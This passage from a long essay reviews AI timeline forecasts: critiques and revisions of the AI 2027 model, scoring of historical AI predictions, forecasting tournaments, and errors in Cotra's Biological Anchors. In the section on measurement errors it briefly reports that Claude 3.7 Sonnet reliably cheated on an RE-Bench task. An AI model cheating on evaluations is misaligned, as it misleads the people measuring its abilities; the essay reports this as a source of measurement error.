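| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
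| Simple sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sum is only a guide, because the median of a sum of skewed estimates is higher than the sum of their medians. The method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The table shows that FutureSearch was more optimistic than the other two about month-long projects, but thought that working without clear feedback would take three to six times as long. A reader could look for evidence on that gap alone, which is an advantage over a single number for the required horizon.

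The entries are mostly guesses. To estimate the feedback gap, Lifland guessed how many months of progress models would lose without repeated scored attempts, what share of the real difficulty this covers, and how much of it earlier progress would already have solved. He asked the AI model o3-mini to combine the three ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and thought that looked about right.

The list of gaps may also be incomplete. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that forecasters who use this method keep finding new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. Playing chess well, for example, once seemed to require general intelligence. The "anything else" row is meant to cover gaps missing from the list, and the forecasters' estimates for it range from three to nearly 15 months.

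FutureSearch's forecasters moved their overall median about another year later, to 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives three reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities: governments might intervene or conflicts might break out, the leading AI companies might have setbacks, and those companies might not make building a superhuman coder their first priority.

### Where the code and the description differed

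titotal also read the program, about 300 lines long, and found that it did not always do what a reader of the report would expect. The report fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and gets saturation sometime in 2026. The program never uses this curve. Each forecaster typed in a range by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The report did list these ranges in a table, so titotal withdrew an accusation of falsehood, but still thought most readers would assume that the fitted curve fed into the forecast.

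The curve was weak evidence anyway. The forecasters had assumed a maximum score of about 2, well above their estimate for the best human. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably rejected that fit because its maximum was about 0.5, while METR's reference solutions score 1. They defended adjusting the dates by judgment, but accepted that the RE-Bench step, which they had added before METR published its time horizons, might not belong in the model.

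A second problem was a real bug, which titotal found by running the model backwards. The program multiplies the speed of research by a factor that grows as AI improves, from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 (Lifland's median) when the superhuman coder arrives. Extended back to 2022, the factor fell well below 1, as if AI had been slowing research down. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end. The program interpolated the whole factor. Halfway through, the two versions give

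1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 and √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

The program therefore had AI speeding up research far too early, which moved the median about nine months earlier. Because this speed-up applied to every run, even the "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially.

Finally, the graph shared publicly as *AI 2027*'s prediction didn't come from its forecasting model. In the graph's caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%. Lifland compared the graph with actual model runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it wasn't representative. People had been plotting new AI systems on the graph to see whether *AI 2027* was on track, but a good match would have been evidence for a rough illustrative curve rather than for the forecasting model.

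*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a forecaster's calculations and graphs should match past data, and argues that titotal's standard is too strict in several places. Lifland and colleagues also give less weight to matching past data, because METR's series is noisy and combines three sets of tasks with different properties. With the bug fixed, their superexponential curve fits past horizons much better and the exponential one fits worse. They admit that this was luck, because they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

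### The replacement model and later updates

The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson, whose suggestions led to the revision of May 2025. It then built a new model. Lifland's medians changed as follows:

| Version | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | December 2028 | 2030 |
| May 2025 | February 2029 | March 2030 | – |
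| Old model with all corrections, December 2025 | November 2029 | – | – |
| New model, December 2025 | late 2030 (replaces both methods) | | mid-2032 |

The largest change in May was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the first method's forecast and eight to the second's. Across all the corrections, Lifland's estimate of the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 under time-horizon extension fell from about 55% to about 30%.

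The AI Futures Model still extends METR's trend, but as a function of effective compute instead of time, so forecast progress slows if investment or chip production slows. Like Davidson's model, it accounts for AI speeding up AI research. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", which can replace all of a company's coders. Later stages depend on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, because faster coding helps less and less once a company runs short of computing power for experiments.

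The new target differs slightly from the old one, so the last row of the table overstates or understates the change by an unknown amount. For the old target, the AI Futures Project puts the new model's median at 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 before. It attributes most of this change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding, and says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

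In his final forecast, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2085. He set his median a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of data. Daniel Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model, although he still felt that the automated coder was no more than five years away.

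The revised model still assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last, but its central estimate of the reduction is now 8% instead of 10%. This assumption is still the most influential one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The model has 33 inputs, while METR's alternative, built partly to avoid such sensitivity, has eight. The two models' central dates are close, but the 21-year spread matters more to a reader who isn't sure about the shape of the curve.

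By mid-2026 the project no longer relied on a single method for forecasting when the automated coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each author gives weights to three methods, and the post adds a simple three-parameter model based on "uplift", or how much AI speeds up its developers' work. The update also allows time for training a new system before it can benefit from better software, which makes very sudden progress less likely. It puts actual progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they aren't directly comparable with Lifland's overall judgment of April 2025, which allowed for politics and economic trouble.

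### Errors in the measurements

All versions of the forecast rely on METR's measurement choices. An error that affects every model equally is fairly harmless. If people who knew the code would have done every task ten times faster, all horizons are ten times too long, and a forecast with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months becomes 15 months later. A factor of ten is plausible for some tasks, since Lifland and Jurkovic mention that newcomers took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own code than people who knew it.

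An error that affects only the newest models distorts the forecast more than one that affects all models equally, because it also changes the slope of the trend. Cheating is a likely source of such errors. Lifland and Jurkovic left out one RE-Bench task because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR had not found a prompt that stopped it. Scorers have to count attempts that involve cheating as failures, count them as successes or drop them.

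Suppose, with invented numbers, that last year's best model had a horizon of one hour, and that this year's has a horizon of four hours if cheating counts as failure and 16 hours if it counts as success. The doubling time is then six months in the first case and three in the second. If it stays constant, the horizon will reach 160 hours, or a month of work, in another 32 months or 10 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon will become infinite in 60 months or 30 months. A forecaster who enters only one of these horizons makes the most important choice in the forecast without mentioning it, so it would be better to run the forecast with each value and publish all the dates.

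The choice of tasks and required reliability can matter even more. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon at 90% reliability is "more like hours or days than months". Which horizon matters for automating AI research depends on how much of that research is easy to check, which METR's trend doesn't measure.

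### Evidence or freedom to fit

One reader of titotal's critique suspected that the authors had adjusted the technical details until they matched their intuitions. Lifland replied in the comments that he had tried not to, but had "probably implicitly" done so to some extent, and he agreed that so many free choices are a reason for distrust. The history of the shrinking curve supports the suspicion, because the authors dropped or downgraded two of their reasons for the curve, promoted one they had not endorsed, and decided that 45% had been too low.

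But the forecasters do seem to respond to criticism. People who wanted to protect the 2027 date would hardly have published these revisions. Every revision in the table made Lifland's forecast later, and the project published the size of most changes, so outsiders could see which ones mattered. The bug was a plain mistake, but the forecasters could have resisted the argument about how to treat diminishing returns. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in large part because of the original model, before he had reviewed the May revision.

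The forecasters have a weaker record of responding to evidence about AI. Their median moved by several years mainly because they improved their formulas, so it was never as firmly tied to METR's data as the graphs suggested. The later dates still fell inside the original 80% range, which for Lifland's time-horizon method ran from October 2025 to 2039, so anyone who used the range instead of the median had less to revise. Lifland's overall judgment also held up better than his model did. He had forecast a superhuman coder for 2030, partly because he expected the model to contain errors he hadn't found.

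titotal concludes that people shouldn't base life decisions on models like this. Lifland answers that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AGI, even if only that it is far away. *The practical value of flawed models* also responds to titotal, and its author had already found a practical use for the published code by setting the chance of the shrinking curve to about zero. That kind of use seems safer than adopting the authors' median. The student can check whether law school still looks worthwhile with automated coding in 2028 and in 2049, and needn't decide which curve is right unless the answers differ.

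Forecasters could make future revisions easier to judge by saying in advance which observations would change the weight they give each curve. From the original starting point, a horizon of about ten hours in March 2027 would favour constant doubling times, and one of about 38 hours would favour shrinking doubling times, provided that someone separately measured how much AI was speeding up research. Telling the two apart would also require enough long tasks, with completion times from enough people. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that no existing benchmark could settle their forecasts for the later gaps.

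## Scoring past forecasts and the reasoning behind them

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so some of their dates have already passed. Scoring these old forecasts might show whether experts deserve more trust than other people and whether some kinds of argument lead to better forecasts than others. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried this with a database of 257 predictions that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when AI would match human abilities.

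Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. This can distort what people meant. "Within about 100 years" becomes 50 years, while "in about 100 years" stays at 100, although both speakers may have meant much the same thing. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* instead records the first year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. Its median is 2037, compared with Armstrong's 2030.

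Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). A common explanation for such predictions is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which counts against the theory.

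They called the cluster of forecasts around "20 years" weak evidence of a habit, which seems right. We would learn nothing from the answer if everyone always said "20 years", but about two-thirds of these people said something else.

### Experts, amateurs and a misread column

The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs', came from a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. One of the eight columns recording how each person had arrived at a date was called "expert authority", and it marked exactly 62 predictions. An AI researcher who gave a reason for a date could therefore count as a non-expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups.

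Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the data meant. He added that Grace could only find the error because they had made their data public. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
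| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person from a set of AI timeline predictions, leaving 65. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers, although these samples are tiny. Neither date has passed, so we can't tell from the difference which group is more accurate. People who make public predictions tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys, probably because people with exciting views are keener to announce them.

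Armstrong and Sotala also worried that recent forecasts might suffer from the same biases as the fifteen predictions that had already failed, because the failed predictions had much the same pattern of waiting times as the rest. But a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed, so a 1970 forecast of AI in 2050 couldn't be in the failed group, however bad its reasoning. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the related point that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is different from comparing old ones with new ones.

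AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times for AI. The exception was six predictions from before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But the 63 researchers in Donald Michie's survey, published in 1973, were apparently more cautious than those six people. The field's reputation for early over-optimism may therefore be due in large part to the few researchers who made public statements.

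Armstrong's median of 2030 is also well within the range that forecasters discuss today. The study showed that people disagreed widely and often said "about 20 years", but it's too early to conclude that most of the 95 predictions were wrong.

### Grading by type of argument

Armstrong and Sotala also sorted predictions by the kind of support behind them. A causal model predicts a result from known causes. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. An "outside view" treats AI as one of a group of similar cases. The remaining categories are philosophical arguments, expert judgment and non-expert judgment.

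These labels don't show which arguments are good, so Armstrong and Sotala added some tests. One test is whether a forecast treats AI as a matter of "grind" or "insight". People can predict fairly well how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A forecaster who derives a date from rising computing power therefore has to show first that AI needs no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step. Yudkowsky later made much the same objection to Biological Anchors, though Cotra had at least discussed the problem.

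One suggested test of a trend is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law seems to pass, as long as there is a market economy and no great catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the date of the next economic revolution from the timing of earlier ones, does worse, because the industrial revolution might have come much later if Europe had lacked coal. The test is also useful for METR's time horizons. With half the investment in AI since 2019, horizons would presumably have grown more slowly, so anyone who extends the trend is also forecasting investment.

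The database can't show whether arguments that pass such tests lead to more accurate dates. The misread column accidentally allowed a comparison between predictions that relied on unexplained expert judgment and all the others, and the two sets had similar dates. Grace doubts that this means much. Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly depends on whether he mentions hardware trends on a given occasion.

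*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applied the scheme to five famous cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field, and the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked that research from outside. By any reasonable standard at the time, the Dartmouth scientists should have been the more reliable forecasters, but they were wildly wrong and Dreyfus was often right. The paper concludes that models do better than expert judgment and that it is very hard to tell in advance who is reliable. Because the five cases were chosen for their fame, they support the second conclusion better than the first.

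### Scores on short-term questions

More recent forecasters have answered questions with deadlines a few years away, so more forecasts can be checked against clear results. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Some of the forecasts were much too optimistic. Prieto reports that when progress fell short of the median forecast, it was in the lowest 10% of the forecast distribution more than half the time. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, this would be expected in only one in five such cases.

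In the 2022 persuasion tournament, most of the surprises about AI went the other way. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published its first scores, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the progress that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
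| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances of at least that much progress, a well-calibrated group should average about 50% over many questions, because the outcome would exceed its median forecast about half the time. Both groups were far below that. But four results are a small sample, and three or four of them probably share a cause, since better language models raise many scores together.

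The experts' forecasts about AI were less wrong than the superforecasters', but that may not be because the experts understood AI better. Climate experts also expected more from green technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The climate experts and AI experts were mostly different people, but both groups may have been optimistic about technologies they knew well, and that optimism happened to be closer to the truth in AI.

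Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of a group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, possibly enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. Still, the results mildly support extrapolating AI trends over two or three years, though they don't help in choosing between projections that diverge only after that.

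Participants' scores for short-term accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The scores therefore didn't show whose long-term views to trust, which was another of the organisers' hopes, and a government can't use them to settle the argument about AI. The result might change with more questions, especially about AI, since skill at predicting the price of hydrogen is not obviously relevant to predicting when AGI will arrive. The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030.

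The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has also underestimated AI progress so far. Its median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test's organisers keep changing its problems, so later scores could be lower, but GPT-5.2 reached the score predicted for 2030 at least four years early.

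Forecasters who know about earlier underestimates can still make new ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, reviewed the forecasts for 2026 that she had made on 14 January. After about a month, her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative to her.

### AI 2027 graded by its own authors

*AI 2027* is harder to score because it is a story about what AI companies will build and when, with figures for benchmark scores, computing power and revenue. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared 15 numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It rated the pace of progress on each one, where 100% means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast.

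The overall result was about 65%, but it depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged within categories first to make computing power count as only one subject, and got 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Something that the scenario places two years after its start would take 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and 29 months at 84%, a difference of eight months. The project reasonably preferred the lower figure because it is more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be.

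In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. It then moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that by mid-2026 the grade had risen to 70–90% and its authors' timelines had become slightly shorter.

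The project judged most of its non-numerical predictions to be on pace, but these judgements are harder to check than those about numerical predictions. It admitted that one passage, about training AI to follow a written specification, was already true when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as the worst chatbot behaviour of 2023–24, but in 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". An outsider might have marked the prediction wrong, but the project called the incident a potential counterexample, noting that the prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted and that it was unclear how far users had prompted Grok.

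Forecasters can misjudge their own predictions. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions turned out surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. The AI Futures Project's assessment of its own predictions is probably more trustworthy, since the project published its calculations in a spreadsheet and gave itself an unflattering overall grade. Independent graders would still be better, especially for the non-numerical predictions.

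Even a grade from independent graders would be a limited test of the authors' forecasts, because the scenario has no probabilities and was faster than some of them expected. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 when *AI 2027* came out, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. Slower progress than in the scenario was therefore roughly what he had predicted, so a grade of 65% is weak evidence of how good his forecast was.

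His record of his own changes may be more useful for that purpose. In July 2025 he moved his forecast to 2033 because of corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools were slowing developers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the new model. If AGI arrives in 2030, readers can see which reasons led him in the wrong direction.

### Biological Anchors, part by part

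Cotra's Biological Anchors report is easier to evaluate piece by piece than a scenario, because each of its main premises has a number. By 2026, people could compare several of these numbers with years of data. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, drew on a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's later version of the model with figures from Epoch AI.

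Cotra and Davidson were close on the growth of spending and the price of computation. Their serious error was to assume that algorithmic progress would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, whereas Epoch's figure was 3.0. They also left out changes in the length of training runs, which made a smaller difference. As a result, effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 they had assumed.

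Alexander describes the distance to AGI in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10¹². If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, covering that distance takes

*t* = 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years.

This is 12/0.556 = 21.6 years at the assumed rate and 12/1.029 = 11.7 years at the measured one. Dividing the assumed total of 3.6 by 1.3 gives an assumed growth in computing power of about 2.8 a year, so one can also correct each input separately:

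| Correction | Computing power | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years needed | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| Computing power only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 17.9 | about 2038 |
| Algorithms only | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13 | about 2033 |
| Both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 | about 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes most of the delay, because errors in a growth rate compound. Underestimating yearly algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.3 produces an error of more than 20,000 times after 12 years, while underestimating the brain's computing power by the same factor would move the date by only about four months at the measured rate.

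The calculation simplifies Cotra's model. With no corrections it gives 2042. Her actual median is 2052 because her trends slow after 2025 and eventually reach ceilings. Covering twelve orders of magnitude by 2052 requires growth by an average factor of only 2.4 a year. The measured rate may not last either, since spending can't keep growing this fast indefinitely.

More of Cotra's error about algorithms came from her evidence than from her judgment. Her main source, on image classifiers, implied that training became about 1.7 times as efficient each year, and she lowered this for a transformative model. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for less than a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. The rest came from her source, so she would still have greatly underestimated progress if she had used its figure unchanged. Alexander explains that later research found very different rates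 of progress for different tasks. Researchers had already made the simplest improvements on the easy task of matching a 2012 image classifier, while the most advanced AI still had a lot of room to improve.

### What the corrected date proves

Alexander thinks the retrospective shows that the forecast had a sound structure but one badly wrong parameter. AI did improve mainly through more computation and measurable gains in efficiency. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030, which Alexander says "matches the current vibes".

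That phrase also shows a weakness in his argument. Because AGI hasn't clearly arrived, he is grading one forecast by its agreement with others that aren't independent of it. Kokotajlo, one of the most influential people with short timelines, has said that his work builds on Cotra's. Correct growth rates also can't confirm Cotra's estimate of how much computation a transformative model needs, which critics found the least believable part.

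Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks people should judge a method by whether each step is valid and the final answer accurate, and Cotra's answer was decades too late. He also thinks people pick the model's inputs to match their intuitions. Other critics add that averaging several estimates only helps if each has some connection to the truth, and they find it alarming that one anchor mostly counts the computation performed by nematode worms. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, but this doesn't satisfy them, because two poor estimates can cancel by luck.

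Yudkowsky's objection is overstated for the growth rates. People could honestly disagree about algorithmic progress in 2020, but researchers have since measured it, so nobody can now choose a rate of 1.3 simply because they prefer a later date. The objection is much more convincing for the amount of computation required, because nobody has measured that.

Yudkowsky's own argument also gets a mixed score. He said that AI would probably come before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or because researchers would find something better. Alexander gives him credit for this reasoning, although the new approach that Yudkowsky emphasised hasn't appeared. But "earlier than 2050" is much easier to get right than a probability for each year, so getting it right is weaker evidence of skill.

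Critics also dispute Alexander's claim that progress followed the path Cotra measured. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. Some recent progress instead came from letting models compute for longer when they answer a question. Alexander accepts that this caused a visible jump in time horizons around 2024 but thinks the jump was too small to change the overall picture. One defender of Cotra adds that computing for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training computation for long.

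Alexander's account also contains errors. He puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's median of 10⁴¹. He also uses METR's time horizons to rule out Cotra's anchor for horizons of seconds, but METR's horizons measure how long tasks are, while Cotra's measure how long training takes to give useful feedback. A model might learn to do day-long tasks mostly from feedback that arrives within seconds.

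Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a correction from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that Cotra's estimate of how much less efficient AI was than the brain had little to do with the AI of 2020. She had relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet her model treats the answer as a measurement of 2020 algorithms and counts later improvements from that baseline. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this.

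The starting date, which Cotra's evidence didn't establish, matters much more with the corrected growth rate. Suppose Cotra's estimate of the computation required really described the algorithms of 2010. At 1.3 times a year, ten years of progress would have reduced the requirement by a factor of about 14 by 2020. At 3.0 times a year, the factor is about 59,000, which would shrink the gap from twelve orders of magnitude to about seven and the wait from 11.7 years to seven.

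## How growing scope affects the quality of a report

Cotra wrote in Biological Anchors that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, the input that later turned out to be most wrong. Yet the report is one of Open Philanthropy's five main reports on when transformative AI might arrive, which together total about 1,185 pages, or 355,000 words, not counting blog posts, spreadsheets and interview notes.

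That count comes from *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022) by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. "Worldview investigation" is the organisation's name for a fairly thorough report that gives a tentative, quantitative answer to a big strategic question, such as when AGI will arrive. Such a report can also examine one consideration that should noticeably change the answer, as the report on the brain's computing power did. Muehlhauser thinks these reports are important because people who want to reduce the risk from AI often can't tell whether a given goal would reduce or increase it. His other examples are Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI (about 90 pages) and his own 2017 report on consciousness (about 485 pages).

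### Why these reports grow

Cotra expected her timelines report to be a fairly simple evaluation of arguments from Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, but complications made it a much longer project. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an 80,000 Hours interview published in 2021, she says the project began with Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy was planning to give away much more money and wanted a firmer basis for dividing it between causes. She says all of the organisation's timeline reports grew in the same way.

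Cotra attributes her report's growing scope partly to the newness of the field. In an established field, researchers learn from senior colleagues how big a result and how complete an argument a paper needs. For example, an economist who studies the effect of a higher minimum wage in one state knows roughly which data and checks a journal will expect. Nobody had set such a standard for AI timelines, so Cotra had no obvious point at which to stop. Someone forecasting transformative AI can always add another chapter on chips, brains or regulation.

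She doesn't regret most of the extra work, and one part of it clearly improved the report. She had an internal draft in November 2019 and began a version for publication in January 2020, with a deadline of 9 March. She then spent about six weeks worrying about how to frame her model. Until then she had asked how much computation it takes to train a transformative model, as if there were a single answer, but the amount falls every year as algorithms improve. She therefore separated the computation needed with 2020 algorithms from later algorithmic progress. The four inputs to her model date from those weeks.

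In the simplified version of Cotra's model described earlier, leaving out algorithmic progress moves the date from 2044 to 2066. Avoiding a 22-year error was worth the six weeks. Algorithmic progress may have received so little research partly because it became a separate part of the model only weeks before the deadline, although Cotra doesn't say so.

Other additions were less useful. Cotra describes a habit of "defensive writing", adding material that is true and easy to explain but only loosely related to the main point. She knew that machine learning experts would read the report, and wrote ten pages of machine learning theory to show that she understood the subject. She was also drawn to hardware forecasting, where she could say things that "didn't sound stupid". The hardest question was horizon length (how soon training gives useful feedback). No textbook covered it, and her answer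 relied mostly on intuition.

Expanding the scope this way can make a report less reliable in practice even if every added page is correct. A reader who finds no mistakes in ten pages of theory may put more trust in the next page, where the important number is a guess. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about several such guesses. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years because that was between the old rate of one to two years and the recent rate of three to four. To limit how far prices could fall, she assumed six orders of magnitude of progress over the next 80 years, half the 12 achieved over the previous 70. She called the point at which algorithmic progress would level off "pretty arbitrary".

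### Deciding which inputs deserve the time

The retrospective on Biological Anchors makes it possible to work out where more research would have helped most. Dividing Astral Codex Ten's twelve-order gap by the assumed yearly growth in effective compute (3.6 times, or 0.56 orders of magnitude) gave a wait of 21.6 years. The table shows how far different mistakes move the date:

| Mistake | Change in the date |
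|---|---|
| Computation required is wrong by a factor of 10 | 1.8 years |
| Computation required is wrong by a factor of 1,000 | 5.4 years |
| Algorithms get 1.7 times better a year, not 1.3 | 3.7 years |
| Algorithms get 3.0 times better a year, not 1.3 | 8.5 years |

The last row is the mistake that Cotra and Davidson made. To move the date as far by misjudging the computation required, they would have had to be wrong by a factor of about 50,000. Open Philanthropy nevertheless published a whole report on the computing power of the brain, where a tenfold error moves the date by less than two years in this calculation. (Cotra's own trends slow down after 2025, so in the fuller calculation a tenfold higher requirement delays the date by seven years. Each model needs its own table.)

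An error in a growth rate matters more when the remaining gap is larger, because the error adds up every year. If only two orders of magnitude remain, correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress shortens the wait by 1.4 years, from 3.6 to 2.2, while a tenfold error in the requirement still moves the date by 1.8 years. Forecasters who believe AGI is close should therefore spend more time estimating the remaining gap and less estimating the growth rate.

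Sensitivity isn't enough to decide where to work, however. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the computation requirement was the most important of her four inputs "by far". In one sense she was right. Her estimates spanned 20 orders of magnitude, which at 1.8 years each makes 36 years. But it is hard to see what research would have narrowed that range much. A better guide to the value of another month's work is

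(years the date moves per unit of error) × (error the month would remove).

In an example with invented numbers, the requirement is uncertain by five orders of magnitude in either direction, and a month of reading about brains would reduce that to four and a half. At 1.8 years per order of magnitude, this removes 0.9 years of uncertainty about the date. Yearly growth is uncertain by 0.15 orders of magnitude in either direction, and a month of work would reduce that to 0.08. Near the assumed rate, an error of 0.1 moves the date by about four years, so this removes nearly three years of uncertainty. The month of work on growth is about three times as useful, even though the requirement remains the more uncertain input.

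Another month would not necessarily have given Cotra the right rate. She knew of only two papers on the subject, and the more relevant one covered six image classifiers. More reading might only have persuaded her to use a wider range, but that would still have helped, because her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Astral Codex Ten describes as current. Open Philanthropy could also have paid someone to try the same measurement on language models, in a narrow study with a short write-up.

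Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have revealed how much algorithmic progress mattered. I think this is true only if the analyst had varied the ceiling on that progress together with its speed. With her thousandfold ceiling, doubling the speed moves the simplified date by only eight months, so someone who changed one input at a time might have concluded that the speed wasn't worth studying. If algorithms in her model improved by a factor of 3.0 a year, they would have reached the ceiling in a little over six years, by 2026. She had called the ceiling arbitrary, and a joint test could have shown her that it was important.

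It is harder to say whether breadth itself made the forecast less accurate. Cotra's forecast was close for the price of computation, which attracted her attention, and worst for algorithmic progress, which she spent the least time on. But her forecast of spending was also close, although its long-run part relied on a loose comparison with projects such as the Apollo programme. Three inputs are too few to establish a link between effort and accuracy. The case does show that an author can write a very long report and still spend little time on the part most likely to make its answer wrong.

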